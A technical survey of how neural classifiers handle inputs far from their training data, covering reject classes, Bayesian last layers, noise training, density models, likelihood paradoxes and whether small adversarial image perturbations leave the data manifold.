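To enclose a decision region, a fully connected classifier needs more units in its last hidden layer than it has inputs. For MNIST, with 784 pixels per image, that means at least 785 units. A layer narrower than the input merges points from inside and outside the boundary, and later layers cannot separate them. If the last hidden layer is as wide as the input, the boundary reaches it as a closed surface. But the output layer's boundary is a flat plane, which cannot contain a closed surface of that dimension.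 One extra unit gives the plane enough dimensions to contain it. With a one-dimensional input, for example, a single increasing unit crosses any given level only once, so enclosing an interval takes at least two units.

The theorem requires activations that give different inputs different outputs, so it excludes plain ReLUs but covers leaky ones, which let a fraction of each negative value through. Meeting the condition does not guarantee a closed boundary. Liu gives a network with two inputs and three hidden units whose boundary stays open because one unit has zero weights. Even a closed boundary may lie far from the data.

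### A class that wins far away

A classifier can instead have an extra "none of these" class to cover inputs far from the training data. Adding this class does not help by itself. If its score is an ordinary output of a ReLU network, Theorem 3.1 applies to the enlarged list of classes, and any of them may have the highest score far from the data.

Rashid and colleagues therefore give the extra class a score that grows faster than the others. In their method, PreLoad, the score of each ordinary class is a weighted sum of the network's last features G(x), plus a constant. The extra class uses the squares of the same features:

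score of "none" = w·G(x)² + b

All the weights in w are positive. As the features grow, their squares eventually outgrow any weighted sum of the features themselves. Rashid and colleagues prove that, whatever the network, no ordinary class's confidence can then tend to 1 far away. For ReLU networks, they also prove that under a mild condition the extra class wins in almost every direction.

The ReLU network on the line has the features max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and gives B a score of 2x for x > 0. We can add an extra class with the score 0.5x² − 2.5. At x = 1 its score is −2, and B still has a probability of 0.87. The extra class's score equals B's at x = 5 and is 27.5 higher at x = 10. The network has in effect learned the earlier example's rule, which rejects every input above 5.

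To test PreLoad, Rashid and colleagues multiplied noise images by 10,000 and set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of ordinary test images. PreLoad accepted none of the scaled noise on any of five datasets. On CIFAR-10, a network with a plain extra class accepted 20% of the noise on average over five runs, with an error bar just as large.

On valid images, however, the squared score made little difference. Across six sets of unfamiliar CIFAR-10-sized images, PreLoad wrongly accepted 6.0%, the plain extra class 5.7% and a standard network 51.1%. Both extra-class methods had trained on 300,000 random pictures, which probably accounts for most of their improvement over the standard network. The theorems describe a limit that valid images never approach, because their pixel values are bounded. Rashid and colleagues leave adversarial examples to future work.

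### Uncertain weights

Bayesian methods attack the same problem by treating the network's weights as uncertain. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, do this only for the last layer of a trained network. They replace its weights with a normal distribution that has mean μ and covariance Σ, and average the predictions over it. With two classes and features φ, the averaged prediction is approximately that of a network whose lead is

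z = μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

Far away, the top and bottom of this fraction both grow in proportion to distance, so z levels off and the confidence approaches a limit below 1. That limit can still be high. If the weight on x in the example has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, the confidence is 0.84 at x = 1 and rises towards 0.96, so the region of B is still open at a threshold of 0.95.

In the experiments, the confidence often fell much further. On noise scaled up 2,000 times, the mean confidence of a ten-class CIFAR-10 network dropped from 98.7% to 17.4%. On MNIST it stayed at 99.9%, which the theorem does not rule out because it covers only two classes. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) removes the remaining confidence in theory by adding infinitely many ReLU features through a Gaussian process,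 a distribution over functions. The variance of the score then grows with the cube of the distance instead of the square, and the prediction becomes maximally uncertain far away.

### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues leave the network as it is and change what it learns. Alongside the training images, they show it noise and penalise confidence there. Let c(z) be the network's confidence on an input z, let Z be a random noise image, and let E stand for the average over such images. Their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), minimises

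(1/N) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ|xᵢ) + λ E[log c(Z)]

The first term is the usual loss on the N training examples. The second is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability on noise. Hein and colleagues set λ to 1 and fill half of each training batch with smoothed noise.

Since noise often has confident regions right beside it, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) penalises the most confident input near each noise image:

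(1/N) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ|xᵢ) + λ E[max log c(u)], where the maximum is over all u with ‖u − Z‖∞ ≤ 0.3

A gradient search with 40 steps finds an approximate maximum for each noise image during training. The tests use a longer search. For CIFAR-10, the mean confidences are:

| Input | Plain training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
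| Optimised noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Adversarially perturbed test images | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

CEDA removes the high confidence on noise but not on inputs close to noise. ACET removes both without reducing accuracy, with a test error of 8.44% compared with 8.87% for plain training. The benefit extends to images of house numbers but not to CIFAR-100, whose images look much more like those of CIFAR-10, so low confidence on noise evidently does not ensure low confidence on every unfamiliar photograph.

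Theorem 3.1 still applies to networks trained with ACET, but uniform noise usually has to be scaled further before these networks label it with high confidence. The median scaling factor for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. The gain is clearer within the range of valid images. When Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled CIFAR-10 noise to that range, the share of noise images labelled with over 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On SVHN, the share was still 50.2% with ACET.

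The last row of the table covers small-perturbation attacks. The attack changed each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 test image by up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit of 8/255. ACET lowered the mean confidence on the perturbed images to 0.633, but many clean images also get moderate confidence. A randomly chosen clean image had higher confidence than a randomly chosen perturbed one only 51.2% of the time, so confidence barely separates the two. The figure was 77.8% on SVHN and 26.7% on CIFAR-100, where perturbed images usually got higher confidence than clean ones.

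Hein and colleagues were somewhat surprised that ACET affected these images, because its penalty applies only around noise. The perturbed images lie close to real ones, where the first term of the loss rewards high confidence.

### Training on other pictures

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich developed at about the same time, trains the network to give all classes equal probabilities on real pictures from outside the training distribution, rather than on noise. In the comparison by Rashid and colleagues, it cut the share of unfamiliar images that a CIFAR-10 network wrongly accepted from 51.1% to 11.7%. But the network still accepted 100% of the noise scaled up 10,000 times, as the standard network did. The added pictures improve the network's behaviour on inputs near them but don't change it in distant parts of the space.

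Newer work has tested detectors of this kind against attackers who slightly alter images to confuse the detector. *RODEO* (2025) exposes a network to outliers adapted to its training set. With ordinary training, the outliers gave no protection against a gradient attack with 1,000 steps, which lowered the detection score on CIFAR-10 from 84.3 out of 100 to 0.0. Adversarial training raised the score under the same attack to 70.2, and the score on clean images rose slightly, to 87.4. But adversarial training does not always help much. On MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of industrial defects, the score with adversarial training still fell from 61.5 to 14.9 under attack.

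### Null samples

A network can also learn a "none" class from artificial images designed to lie between or around the real classes. *Utilizing a null class to restrict decision spaces* (Roos, 2020) began with three-pixel images, because their whole input space, a cube, could be mapped. The two classes were a falling and a rising step in brightness. Ordinary training split the entire cube between them. When half the training samples were random noise labelled "null", the two classes' regions shrank tightly around the real examples.

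Random noise cannot fill MNIST's 784-dimensional input space, so Roos added two other kinds of null sample: averages of two images of different digits, and images of digits cut into tiles and shuffled. He then attacked an ordinary network with single-step perturbations and tested the networks with a null class on the resulting images. Networks trained only on uniform noise did little better than the ordinary one. Networks also trained on averaged and shuffled digits assigned a wrong digit to almost none of the perturbed images, and their accuracy on clean images stayed near 99%.

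Averaged digits work by opening a gap between the classes. On the line, the average of the two centres is 0, and null samples there might make the network reject everything from −0.5 to 0.5. A tiny change could then no longer make the network classify the input at 0.05 as A. But the gap also contains about 24% of the genuine examples of B. Handwritten digits overlap far less than the two bell curves, so the gap does little harm on clean MNIST images.

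The drawback is that the best networks rejected nearly every image that Roos had perturbed by more than 0.1 per pixel, including many digits that a person reads easily. Robust accuracy counts these rejections as failures. Rejection does stop an attacker who wants a 4 read as a 9, but it doesn't stop one who only wants the 4 to go unread.

More seriously, Roos never attacked the null-trained networks directly. All his perturbed images were made using the ordinary network, so the experiment measures resistance to one weak black-box attack. An attacker with the gradients of a null-trained network could search for changes that make it choose another digit instead of the null class. Roos lists PGD attacks and tests on photographs as future work. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) has a similar limit by design, because it aims to stop images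 made for one network from fooling another. It trains the network on adversarial examples, assigning a higher null probability to larger perturbations.

### Tight regions or wide margins?

Part of the difficulty is that closing a region can conflict with making the classifier resist small changes to its input. In *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis*, Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues (2022) contrast their approach with open-set recognition, where boundaries should fit tightly around the known classes and leave the rest of the space for unknown ones. They argue that a boundary should stay as far from the data as possible to resist small changes. Closing the region of B at 5 leaves a training example at 4 only one unit from rejection, whereas the open region had no boundary on that side.

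Paknezhad and colleagues generate unlabelled points by adding noise around the training data, and penalise rapid changes in the network's output there. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet, this moved the boundaries further from the data than applying the same penalty to training images alone. The networks also became less confident about unknown classes, so a smoother output can help with both robustness and unknown classes. Their evidence for robustness comes from well-known attacks and measures of distance to the boundary. A reject rule can achieve both goals only if rejection is an acceptable outcome, because the boundary with "none" may then lie close to the data while the distance to any other class stays large.

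## Does a generative classifier close its own regions?

A generative classifier computes p(x), the overall likelihood of an input, but Bayes' rule divides by it, so the class probabilities add up to 1 however unlikely the input is. These probabilities depend on the input only through the ratios between the class likelihoods, so they lose the information in p(x) that ought to help with inputs that resemble no class.

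In the example on the line, the log-odds of B against A are

log [p(x|B) / p(x|A)] = (x + 1)²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = 2x

The squared terms cancel and leave the same straight line as in the two-ReLU network. At x = 10 the density is very low under both classes, about 10⁻¹⁸ under B and 2 × 10⁻²⁷ under A, so the confidence in B is again about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ and its acceptance region is as open as before.

If A has variance 4 and B still has variance 1, the squared terms no longer cancel, and points far to the right are labelled A, as in the earlier example with a narrower B. B wins only between −0.24 and 3.57. At x = 10, the density is 5 × 10⁻⁸ under A and still 10⁻¹⁸ under B. B's region is now closed, but only because every other point on the line is labelled A. With a confidence threshold of 0.95, A's acceptance region has a second piece that extends from 5.05 to infinity.

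The classifier's confidence far from the training data depends on the tails of the curves, and there are no training examples in the tails to check them against. If both classes followed Laplace distributions, whose density falls as exp(−|x − centre|), the log-odds would be 2 and the confidence 0.88 at every point above 1.

### Adding a constant to every likelihood

A simple repair is to add the same small constant η to the likelihood of every class before dividing. With η = 0.001, the example becomes

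p(B|x) = (p(x|B) + 0.001) / (p(x|A) + p(x|B) + 0.002)

At x = 1 the constant is negligible compared with B's density of 0.399, and the confidence is still 0.88. At x = 10 the constant is much larger than both densities, and the confidence is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.95, B's acceptance region used to run from 1.47 to infinity. It now runs from 1.50 to 3.48 and contains 30% of B's examples, down from 32%. The boundary between the labels stays at 0 because the constant raises both densities equally.

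Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, use this repair in a classifier with one generative model per digit. Their reason is that people would not favour any class for an unrecognisable image. The log-likelihood of an image can run to hundreds or thousands, so a fixed constant could easily be far too large or far too small. They therefore multiply each log-likelihood by a factor α first:

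p(y|x) = (exp(αℓ_y) + η) / Σ_c (exp(αℓ_c) + η)

Here ℓ_y is the estimated log-likelihood of the image under class y. Training sets α to minimise the classification loss, and η is the value that gives a median confidence of 0.9 on clean test images. Schott and colleagues also tried the constant η in ordinary convolutional networks, where it did not help with unrecognisable images. That makes sense, since η dominates only where every score is low, and nothing makes an ordinary network's scores decrease far from the data.

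### Three reject rules

A generative classifier can reject unlikely inputs instead of lowering its confidence on them. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) propose three rules for rejecting inputs.

Marginal detection rejects an input if its −log p(x) exceeds the average over the training data by more than a chosen number of standard deviations. On the line, rejecting every x with p(x) below 0.001 leaves only the interval from −4.25 to 4.25. This closes both regions and rejects fewer than one in a thousand examples of B.

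Logit detection applies a separate limit for each class to −log p(x, y), where y is the label that the input received. If the generative classifier chose the label, this rule is close to marginal detection. With ten classes, the chosen class contributes at least a tenth of p(x), so log p(x, y) and log p(x) differ by at most log 10, or about 2.3. The two rules can differ more when the label comes from another model. At x = 2, for example, p(x) is an unremarkable 0.12, but if another model labels the input A, logit detection uses p(x, A), which is only 0.002.

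Divergence detection uses only the output probabilities. It averages them over the training examples of each class and rejects an input whose probabilities are too far from the average for its label. This can catch ambiguous inputs but does not close regions. The probability of B averages 0.78 over B's own examples and is 1.00 at x = 10. This difference of 0.22 is about the same as that of a typical example of B, so any reasonable limit accepts the input. Li and colleagues also note that this rule does not tie acceptance to the data, and that it works with any classifier, generative or not.

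### Classification by synthesis

*Safer Classification by Synthesis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) avoids dividing by p(x) because its method does not compute probabilities. The method trains one image generator per class and searches each generator's inputs for the output closest to the test image in L2 distance. The label is the class of the closest match, and a smaller distance means higher confidence. On the line, if B's generator can produce anything from −2 to 4, its closest output to x = 10 is 6 units away, no matter how much farther away A's closest output is.

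To test this, they trained classifiers on MNIST and added 31,460 handwritten characters from Omniglot to the test set, after removing characters that look like digits. The Omniglot images made up 76% of the test set, and any label a classifier gave them counted as an error. They measured each classifier's error rate on the images it accepted. This rate should fall to zero as the confidence threshold for accepting an image rises.

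An ordinary convolutional network's error rate never fell below 6.1%. The network gave 5,644 images a confidence of exactly 1, to the precision of the computer's arithmetic, and 343 of them were Omniglot characters. Rounding may have made this worse, because the logits behind those identical confidences could still have differed. The generative classifiers' error rate did fall to zero. The best match was typically at a distance of around 10⁻³ for a digit and around 10⁻² for an Omniglot character that the network had labelled with full confidence.

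The generative classifiers were less accurate on ordinary digits than the convolutional network. One type of generator reached 97.81% and another 98.35%, while copying the label of the nearest training image gave 96.91%. Some generators could produce passable images of the wrong digit, such as an 8 that resembled a 5. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried using the generators to reject images and the convolutional network to label the rest. At every share of accepted images, this combination's error rate was no higher than that of the network alone. The result covers only MNIST, and they knew of no generator at the time that could do the same for ImageNet photographs.

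### A network with two density models

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, keep an ordinary network for the labels and use density models only to adjust its confidence. One density, p(x|in), describes the training data. The other, p(x|out), describes everything else, for which they use a large collection of miscellaneous small pictures. With M classes, the adjusted probability is

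p(y|x) = [p(y|x, in) p(x|in) + (λ/M) p(x|out)] / [p(x|in) + λ p(x|out)]

The network supplies p(y|x, in), and λ is the assumed ratio of outside inputs to familiar ones, set to 1. The resulting class probabilities stay close to the network's own where p(x|in) is much larger than p(x|out), and are all about 1/M where it is much smaller.

If a generative classifier with equally common classes supplies p(y|x, in), the formula simplifies to adding λp(x|out) to the likelihood of every class. Schott and colleagues add a constant η instead, which amounts to assuming that outside inputs are spread evenly over the whole space, apart from the scaling by α.

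The guarantee follows from a bound on the probability of any class:

p(y|x) ≤ (1/M) [1 + ((M − 1)/λ) · p(x|in)/p(x|out)]

Confidence thus falls to its minimum wherever the ratio of the densities goes to zero. Meinke and Hein control that ratio by building each density from 100 normal distributions and requiring every outside component to be wider than every inside one. Wider normal distributions fall more slowly, so the ratio goes to zero far from the data. Their theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which no class probability exceeds (1 + ε)/M. They chose normal distributions over more powerful generative models because nobody could control the likelihoods of those models far from the data.

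On the line, p(x|in) can be the average of the two class densities, and p(x|out) a bell curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 10. The adjusted confidence of the two-ReLU network is then 0.82 at x = 1 and 0.5 at x = 10. If the outside curve were narrower than the inside ones, the ratio of p(x|in) to p(x|out) would grow with distance, and the adjusted confidence would again be close to 1 far from the data.

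A second result limits the confidence throughout a ball around a given point. For each of 200 uniform noise images, Meinke and Hein found the largest ball in which their method's confidence provably stays within 10% of the minimum. They then searched these balls for inputs to which each method assigns high confidence, using 500 gradient steps and 50 random starts. An attack succeeded if it reached a confidence above the median for real test images. Attacks always succeeded against a plain network and against outlier exposure, on all five datasets, and never against their own method. Attacks on ACET, which trains on the most confident points around outside images, succeeded between 0% and 3.5% of the time. The choice of balls favours Meinke and Hein's method, because its confidence is guaranteed to be low there.

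The guarantee reduces accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10 the test error was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for the plain network. But the density models did not improve detection of ordinary unfamiliar pictures. A common measure of detection is the AUROC, the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and SVHN as the unfamiliar ones, it was 98.2% with the density models and 98.8% with outlier exposure, which trained on the same miscellaneous pictures.

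This method does not protect against small-perturbation attacks either. The adjustment never changes which class has the highest probability, so any perturbation that flips the network's label also flips the final label.

### Bell curves in feature space

Modelling a network's internal features is easier than modelling pixels. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take a trained classifier and fit a multivariate normal distribution to the features of each class. Each class has its own mean μ_c, but all share one covariance matrix Σ. Their score for an input with features f(x) is

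M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

This score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, which gives less weight to deviations in directions where the features vary more. Apart from constants, the score is the log-density under the nearest class.

Because the classes share a covariance matrix, the squared terms cancel in Bayes' rule, as they did on the line. The rule then gives a softmax of linear scores, which is what the last layer of an ordinary classifier computes. Lee and colleagues take this as a hint that the features of a trained network might follow such distributions. Other distributions lead to the same softmax, so this doesn't prove it, but labelling images by the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the original last layer.

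In the example, the squared distances from x = 10 are 81 to B and 121 to A. The softmax uses only half their difference, 20, which makes B almost certain. The Mahalanobis score keeps the distance to B. It is −81 at x = 10 and 0 at the centre of B, so a threshold on the score closes the region.

Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network, setting each threshold to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The network's ordinary confidence rejected 32.5% of SVHN images, and the Mahalanobis score rejected 54.5%. The Mahalanobis score's rejection rate rose to 96.4% when they also nudged each input in the direction that increases its score and combined scores from several layers, using weights fitted to validation examples.

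These results depend on the tuning. Meinke and Hein used only the last feature layer and tuned the Mahalanobis score once, on miscellaneous pictures. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 91.5%, lower than the 95.8% for plain confidence. Their search for confident inputs near noise images also succeeded against the score every time, on all five datasets, even though the score closes regions in feature space.

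### Higher likelihood for the wrong pictures

Reject rules based on p(x) assume that unfamiliar inputs get low likelihoods. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this is often false for deep generative models of images. They trained Glow, a model that computes exact likelihoods by transforming images into normally distributed noise. They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

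Glow trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 scored 3.46 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on the house numbers of SVHN, where a lower score means a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 pixel values in an image, the difference averages about 3,300 bits in favour of SVHN, which was not in the training data. Similarly, a model trained on FashionMNIST's small greyscale pictures of clothes gave higher likelihoods to MNIST digits, and a model trained on celebrity faces gave higher likelihoods to SVHN. PixelCNN and variational autoencoders showed the same pattern, and averaging five Glow models did not help. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihoods of all, scoring 0.59 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

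A reject rule that accepts most CIFAR-10 images would therefore accept an even larger share of SVHN house numbers and blank squares. But a model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images.

Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation starts from the peak of a bell curve. Suppose a broken sensor reads exactly 1 every time. Each reading lies at the peak of class B's density and has a log-density of −0.92, while genuine examples of B average −1.42 because they are spread around the peak. This gap is only 0.5 with one number per input, but it grows to 1,536 with 3,072 independent numbers.

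"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" approximates the log-likelihood of real images with a quadratic around the average image. If two datasets have the same average and the log-density curves downwards, as it does around the peak of a bell curve, the dataset that varies less gets the higher likelihood. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar averages, but SVHN varies less in all three colour channels, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as the paper puts it. If this explanation is right, pulling an image's pixel values towards mid-grey should also raise its likelihood, and it did for both datasets. The approximation is crude, and the full calculation applies only to a simplified form of Glow, but that form also gave SVHN the higher likelihood.

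### Typicality and two-sided thresholds

A natural response is to reject inputs whose likelihood is either too high or too low. Li and colleagues suggest such a two-sided threshold in a footnote and leave it to future work. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) develops the idea into a statistical test.

In high-dimensional spaces, almost no samples fall where the density is highest. For example, the density of a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √3072, or 55, from it. The region where samples fall is called the typical set. Treating points outside this set as suspicious makes little sense on a line, because it would flag the exact centre of B, but in the space of images real data hardly ever lie near the point of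 highest density.

The test takes a batch of M inputs and rejects the whole batch if

|−(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H| > ε

H is the average of −log p(x) over the training set. ε is calculated from simulated batches of held-out data. The table shows the share of unfamiliar batches that the test rejected when Glow was the model.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
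|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test rarely rejected familiar batches, but a classifier usually has to decide about one image at a time, and even two images were often too few for the test to detect unfamiliar ones. In some cases larger batches did not help either. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 images had almost exactly the same distribution of likelihoods as the faces, so no likelihood threshold could separate them. An attacker could also get around the test by mixing blank images with static, since blank images score above the accepted range and static should score below it, so some mixture of the two should fall inside.

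*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) raises a more basic difficulty. The theory of typical sets concerns long sequences of independent values, and an imperfect model trained on a finite dataset may not be able to turn an image into such a sequence. A later variant replaces the likelihood with the size of its gradient. According to *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024), it does better on several benchmarks, despite criticism of the underlying hypothesis.

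### Likelihood ratios

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blame features that familiar and unfamiliar inputs share. They trained a model on the DNA of known bacteria and used its likelihoods to detect bacteria discovered later. The AUROC was only 0.626, where 0.5 is chance, because the likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C in a sequence. In images, backgrounds could have a similar effect.

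Their remedy is to train a second model on the same data after randomly changing some of the letters or pixel values, typically 10% to 20%. The changes destroy the specific patterns but leave the general statistics largely intact. The score is

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is the second model. If both models capture the background equally well, its contribution cancels. The ratio improved detection considerably on both images and DNA. It does need a suitable amount of random change, which Ren and colleagues choose with the help of other unfamiliar data or simulated examples.

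A theoretical reason to prefer ratios to raw likelihoods is that density depends on how the data are represented. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that even a perfect density model can fail for this reason. On the line, we can replace each x by the share of all examples that lie below it. No information is lost, but the examples are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every point has a density of exactly 1, including the one that used to be x = 10. Neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can then reject anything. More generally, Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change of representation can produce almost any ranking of the points by density.

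A ratio of two densities avoids this problem, since a change of representation multiplies both by the same factor. Bayes' rule and the formula of Meinke and Hein share this advantage. But someone has to specify the second density, which means deciding in advance what unfamiliar inputs look like.

### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Better generative models have not removed the problem. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025), Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, on CIFAR-10, and it still gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports the same effect for Glow and finds it strongest when the training images are more complex than the unfamiliar ones. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based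 OOD Detection* (2026) is one of the continuing attempts to fix this in flow-based models such as Glow. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises earlier remedies, including typicality and likelihood ratios, for reducing everything a model has learned to one or a few numbers. Its own method uses likelihoods from all parts of a model, but it judges batches rather than single inputs.

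Likelihood works better on features. Ding and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the features of ImageNet pictures and tested it on four sets of unfamiliar photographs. With features from a vision transformer, its average AUROC was 96.4%, compared with 96.0% for the much simpler Mahalanobis score. But the Mahalanobis score did better with the other five supervised networks they tried.

It is unclear whether a more accurate density model improves detection. Ding and colleagues found that detection improved as their model fitted the features more closely. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) fitted normal distributions to the features of a different network and found that making the fit worse steadily improved detection. It concludes that generative models are not a principled solution to the problem. The choice of features seems to matter more than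 the density model. Using the same diffusion method and no labels, Ding and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 93.2% on the features of one self-supervised network and 63.8% on those of another.

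## Do small adversarial changes leave the data distribution?

Reject rules and density models can handle inputs far from the training data. Many researchers expected them to stop small-perturbation attacks as well, and the designers of PixelDefend, an early defence of this kind, reported that attacked images had unusually low likelihoods. The argument has three steps:

1. Real images occupy a tiny part of the input space, and an attack that changes the label moves an image out of it.
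2. A good model of the training data gives the new point a low likelihood.
3. A rule that rejects unlikely inputs therefore stops the attack while still accepting nearly all real images.

In the example on the line, the argument fails at the first step. The attack that moves an input from 0.05 to −0.05 ends at a point exactly as likely as the original, because p(x) is symmetric around 0. The argument might still hold for images, because classes of photographs overlap much less than the two bell curves do.

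### How tightly must a region fit?

A closed region can contain every attacked image. Suppose a classifier accepts any input within a distance r of a training image. If r is larger than the perturbation budget, the classifier always accepts an attacked copy of a training image. Reducing r below a budget of 8/255 would be impractical because the classifier would then reject almost every new photograph. It would accept one only if every pixel value were within 8 brightness steps of the corresponding value in a single training photograph. A useful model has to identify which points between the training images could be real photographs, at a scale of a few brightness steps.

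The gaps between classes are much wider than that. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found, next to the perturbation budgets they consider typical.

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image | Smallest distance from a training image | Typical budget |
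|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the classes) | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In all four datasets, an image attacked within the budget stays closer to its original than to any training image of another class.

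Yang and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists for data of this kind. It gives each input the label of the class with the nearest member. If the smallest distance between two classes is 2r, a real image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. After an attacker changes it by less than r, it is less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the label stays the same. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, over three times the budget. However, building this classifier requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, and a training set contains only a sample.

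### Attacks that leave the manifold and attacks that stay on it

Researchers often picture real images as lying on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested whether attacks move images off this manifold. They made a dataset with a known manifold by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They attacked a convolutional network with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value. For each attacked image, they searched for the closest image that their program could produce from the same letter and font. The closest image was almost always the original, so the attacks had moved the images nearly at right angles to the manifold. A cruder test on handwritten characters, which approximated the manifold from each image's 50 nearest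 neighbours, gave the same result.

*GeoDetect* (2026) reports a similar effect in CLIP, a newer model, where attacks push an image's features into directions that clean images rarely use. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) suggests why small changes so easily move an image off the data distribution. In the networks it examines, the images that a network confidently assigns to a class span far more dimensions than the natural images of that class. It argues that networks probably cannot become robust until this difference shrinks, which would mean that open regions and small-perturbation attacks have the same cause.

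This evidence supports the first step of the argument only for attackers who have no reason to stay on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues also searched for misclassified images on the manifold. For real datasets, they trained a generative model for each class and altered its latent code, the short list of numbers from which it generates an image, instead of the pixels. They found, for example, a handwritten 8 without its tail and a pullover without its collar. Such images were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. They also became rarer as more training data lowered the test error, while the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. Stutz and colleagues therefore regard them as ordinary test errors that an attacker has searched for. Because the generative models are imperfect, some of these images may not lie exactly on the true manifold.

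Testing movements along the manifold and at right angles to it separately can miss adversarial examples that combine the two. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which all the data lie on a line segment of length 1 in a plane and have the same label. Suppose that the budget is 0.1 and that the decision boundary is well over 0.1 from the segment, except at 100 narrow dips that come within 0.05 of it and together cover 1% of its length. Moving along the segment never changes the label, and moving at right angles to it changes the label for only 1% of the points. But every point is close enough to a dip that a diagonal movement within the budget changes its label.

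Attackers can also adapt to detectors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors and concluded that adversarial examples need not have the properties researchers had believed intrinsic to them. An attack that ignores the detector may leave traces that an adaptive attack avoids.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues designed a dataset that allows an exact test of the off-manifold explanation (*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, 2018). The inputs are points in 500-dimensional space, spread evenly over two spheres with the same centre. One class lies on the sphere of radius 1 and the other on the sphere of radius 1.3.

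They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with gradient steps, rescaling the input to its original length after each step so that it stayed on its sphere. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error they found was 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

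If data is uniformly distributed on a sphere, an attacked point that stays on the sphere is exactly as likely as the original. Even a perfect model of p(x) would give no reason to reject it.

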